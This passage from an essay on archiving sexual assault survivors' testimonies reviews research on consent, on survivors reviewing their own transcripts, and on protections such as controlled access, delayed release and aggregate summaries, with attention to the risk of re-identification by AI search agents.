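Campbell, Goodman-Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Open science and data sharing in trauma research*, asked the 32 survivors of sexual assault how researchers should handle consent for sharing interviews. Nobody declined to take part after learning that the transcripts would go to a national archive, but the survivors wanted a say in the sharing and a role in protecting their own privacy and safety. They described the interview as their own story of trauma and abuse, and said that having no control over who received it would be disempowering. When the team offered to remove material before archiving, none of the survivors had anything substantive taken out.

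These 32 people might have been willing because they trusted the team. A companion study, *Understanding sexual assault survivors' perspectives on archiving qualitative data* (Campbell, Goodman-Williams and colleagues, 2022), supports this. All the participants consented to archiving, and the vast majority were positive about it because they wanted to help other survivors. They said it mattered that the project aimed to help survivors and used participatory action research, in which researchers work with the people a study concerns. If that trust was decisive, the result may not hold for an organisation that survivors know less well, or for a company that wants testimonies to train a model.

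The survivors might also have weighed the risk and accepted it. Their wish for control suggests that they took it seriously, and people who have already told their story to the police and a court may feel they have less to lose from an edited transcript. But the team removed names, dates and details of the assault by default, and participants who knew this had less reason to ask for cuts themselves. This makes it hard to tell how much risk they thought they were accepting. The two participants who asked for extra removals may have been concerned about identifying details rather than the substance of their accounts.

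Survivors also could not have foreseen how easily AI agents would search for the people in a text. The interviews took place in 2019 and 2020, when a stranger would have had to search by hand. A survivor who agreed then accepted a smaller risk than she would face if the same transcript became public today.

The evidence fits all three explanations, and they probably all played a part. A new study could separate them by showing survivors what a search agent found in a sample transcript and then asking the same questions.

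The way the team found its participants also limits the result. According to the archive record, *Evaluating a Victim Notification Protocol for Untested Sexual Assault Kits (SAKs)* (Campbell, 2023), everyone eligible was a survivor whose forensic evidence police in one US city had left untested for years before finding a DNA match and reopening the case. All of them agreed to help with the prosecution. Of the 112 survivors who qualified, advocates could reach only 44, and 32 gave interviews. People who had moved away or stopped answering calls from anyone connected with the case might have felt differently about an archive. Even among survivors like those interviewed, 32 acceptances out of 32 are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 9%.

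The same record shows how a study's description can help an intruder. A reader who knows the recruitment rules has only 112 candidates to consider, so one or two uncommon details could single someone out. According to the record, the November 2023 release was documentation only, so the lack of reported identifications does not show whether people could be identified from the edited transcripts.

In *A dataset without a code book*, Khan, Hirsch and Zeltzer-Zubida (2024) doubt that survivors would speak as freely if they expected their interviews to be shared. In their own research on sexual violence among students, people told their stories partly because the team promised to guard those stories and protect their identities. Some interviewees had committed assaults themselves. Khan and colleagues say that victims report fewer than 5% of assaults, largely because they fear publicity.

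They apply this argument to a study by Jessica Mozersky and colleagues, in which 28 out of 30 people who had given interviews on subjects such as substance abuse and sexual health supported sharing them with other researchers. The interviewees gave their opinions afterwards, so the study can't show what they would have said in the original interviews if they had known about the sharing. The objection is fair, but it applies less to the 32 assault survivors, who learned about the archive before deciding to take part. Even so, some of them may have held back things they would have told a researcher in confidence.

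The disagreement may arise partly because the studies involved different groups of people. Campbell's participants had all gone to the police, while most of the experiences of Khan's student interviewees had probably never reached any authority. A charity that collects stories from people who have told nobody else should expect those people to be more like Khan's interviewees.

Support for sharing is also conditional. Many of Mozersky's participants did not want the general public to have their interviews, and expected researchers to remove their identities before sharing them. *Potentially Identifying Variables Reported in 100 Qualitative Health Research Articles* likewise found that participants support sharing as long as the data are de-identified. Someone who agrees to have her interview archived for researchers has not agreed to publication on the web, where the foreman can read her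 words and anyone can give them to a search agent.

### Letting survivors check their own transcripts

A survivor knows things about her own story that a reviewer cannot look up. In the brain injury study, one woman did not want her family to recognise her in the published extracts. In *Participant Anonymity in the Internet Age* (2015), Saunders, Kitzinger and Kitzinger explain that only she could protect herself from being recognised, because the researchers could not guess which fragments a relative would remember. After choosing the extracts they wanted to use, they sent one interviewee her transcript and invited her to delete parts of it.

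Survivors can also say what they want to keep. A mother in the study believed that her injured son's spirit had merged with that of his identical twin. The researchers had planned to replace "twin" with "brother", as a careful outside reviewer might have done, but the passage would then have made no sense and lost the part that mattered most to her. When they discussed it with her, she told them not to worry, because anyone interested would recognise such an unusual family anyway.

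Consent at the start of an interview can't cover what someone has not yet said. One man accepted that readers might identify him, since the media had already reported his story. During the interview, he described taking rubber gloves into the care home because he was thinking of killing his relative. When the interviewer suggested putting that passage under another pseudonym, he quickly agreed, because he would never have told it to a journalist. Relias Media's *Avoid 'deductive' disclosures by revamping informed consent* describes a similar proposal from a researcher named Kaiser to offer a second consent form after the interview, with choices about how researchers may use what the person said.

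But survivors may not know what a model could find. Ilse would know that the foreman remembers the boots, but she might never have seen the newspaper report that connects the flood with the cannery. The people Wang and colleagues tested were also poor at predicting what a model could infer from a text.

Some clues appear only after the survivor has approved the text. Saunders and colleagues interviewed families who later went to court, and the researchers could not know which details a judgment would make public. One published judgment called a patient only "M" but gave her age, her job and the circumstances of her illness. Her job would have seemed harmless in an interview recorded before the hearing. The team therefore added a warning to its consent form for anyone who was, or might later be, talking to the media or posting online, that unusual events or similar wording in both accounts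 could reveal who was speaking. A new version of that warning should probably mention search agents too.

Rereading can be distressing, so Campbell's team did not ask survivors to check their edited transcripts. In the brain injury study, some people welcomed further contact about anonymity, but others did not want to keep returning to painful memories. One man whose relative had died was trying to move on and just wanted the researchers to make good use of what he had said.

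A charity could ask the survivor what she knows without giving her the whole transcript. Near the end of the interview, while she is already talking about what happened, the interviewer could ask who else knows about each unusual event and whom she is afraid of. After the search test, staff could show her a short list of the passages that produced leads, with what the model found, and ask which she wants to change. She should be free to refuse even this short review, or to nominate someone she trusts to do it.

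Saunders and colleagues spent more than a month's labour anonymising 20 interviews and ran out of resources before they had finished all the interviews they had permission to share. That work mostly covered names, places and other obvious identifiers. They made the finer decisions later, one extract at a time.

### Protections that do not depend on editing

Controlled access, where the holder decides who may read a testimony, matches what many of Mozersky's participants wanted. The American Voices Project, a large US interview study, uses it for conversations that include accounts of sexual assault. According to *Sexual assault and the matrix of harm*, which draws on the project, participants are "at extreme risk of being identifiable". The project promised never to reveal who had taken part, and gives researchers access on secure servers only after an ethics board has approved their plans.

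Researchers sometimes choose controlled access because acquaintances might recognise participants. *Counseling at all contacts for postpartum contraceptive use* reports on interviews in a small area of Ethiopia with few health facilities. Its researchers did not think any editing could fully prevent local people from working out who had spoken, so they share the transcripts only under a negotiated agreement. Such an agreement would keep Ilse's account from the foreman, who is unlikely to get an ethics board's approval, but not from an approved researcher who happens to know her. It also would not stop that researcher from pasting her account into an outside company's chatbot, though a secure server can help prevent this.

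Outsiders can check a study's findings without an archive. Khan and colleagues suggest that researchers hire someone to compare the claims in a book with the original notes and transcripts. This gives one more person access to the material instead of thousands.

A legal ban on re-identification can discourage those with something to lose, such as a university or a newspaper. In M's case, a court barred reporters from approaching 65 people connected with her and from going within 50 metres of her care home without permission. It also banned publishing information about the case on Facebook or Twitter. The published judgment still contained details that could identify her family. A ban might deter the foreman from posting Ilse's name, but he could still recognise her when he reads the narrative.

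Delayed release helps mainly against acquaintances. If the charity waits 40 years, the foreman may be dead or may no longer care, and knowing where Ilse used to work won't help him find her. Strangers may find it easier to identify her after the delay, because newspapers will have digitised more of their archives and search tools will have improved. The AOL search histories were still identifiable about 20 years after their release. Ilse's daughter may also still be alive, so the charity would have to repeat its checks before publishing.

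A summary across many accounts can protect against both groups. The charity could report that 18 of 60 women said an employer had kept their passports, without publishing any one woman's story. The summary has to cover a large number of women, and the charity has to be careful when updating it. If the charity changes the figure to 19 of 61 after one more interview, anyone who knows that Ilse was the new participant learns her answer. A summary also leaves out the boots, the road and the other details that make her account personal.

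Khan and colleagues argue that thorough anonymisation would cause a similar loss, leaving so little of each account of sexual violence that other researchers could not use it. Kaiser thinks the loss of really valuable information is fairly rare, but adds that nobody has studied how often it happens. Both may be right, since much health research is about common experiences, while a testimony often matters because of what was unusual.

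Some people would rather use their own names, including several families in the brain injury study, who felt that the injury and then the care system had taken away their relative's identity. Saunders and colleagues usually refused, because the patient could not consent and naming one person could expose others. In a later project, the researchers filmed some families for a public website. Participants approved their own short biographies and could view the film or transcript. One person used her own voice, slightly disguised, without her picture.

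Choosing to be named doesn't protect a survivor from intruders, but it makes the risk clear from the start and can give her public credit for her own words. It doesn't protect the other people in her story. UCSB Library gives the example of the Netflix series *Baby Reindeer*, where a keyword search on Twitter quickly revealed the real person behind an invented name. If Ilse published under her own name, readers could find her daughter, and perhaps the other women from the cannery, without having to search for the flood.

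| Protection | Strangers | Acquaintances | Institutions with their own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Stops most, unless the files leak | Stops most, unless they work with the data | Stops those without approval or legal powers |
| Ban on re-identification | Deters those the law can reach | Can't stop recognition, but may deter them from telling others | Deters most |
| Delayed release | Protects only until publication | May outlast their interest or their lives | Helps if they destroy old records |
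| Summary across many accounts | Stops nearly all | Stops most if the group is large | Stops most if the group is large |
| Choice to be named | Stops none | Stops none | Stops none |

*Likely effect of each protection if the holder applies it properly. These are judgements, because no experiment has compared them.*
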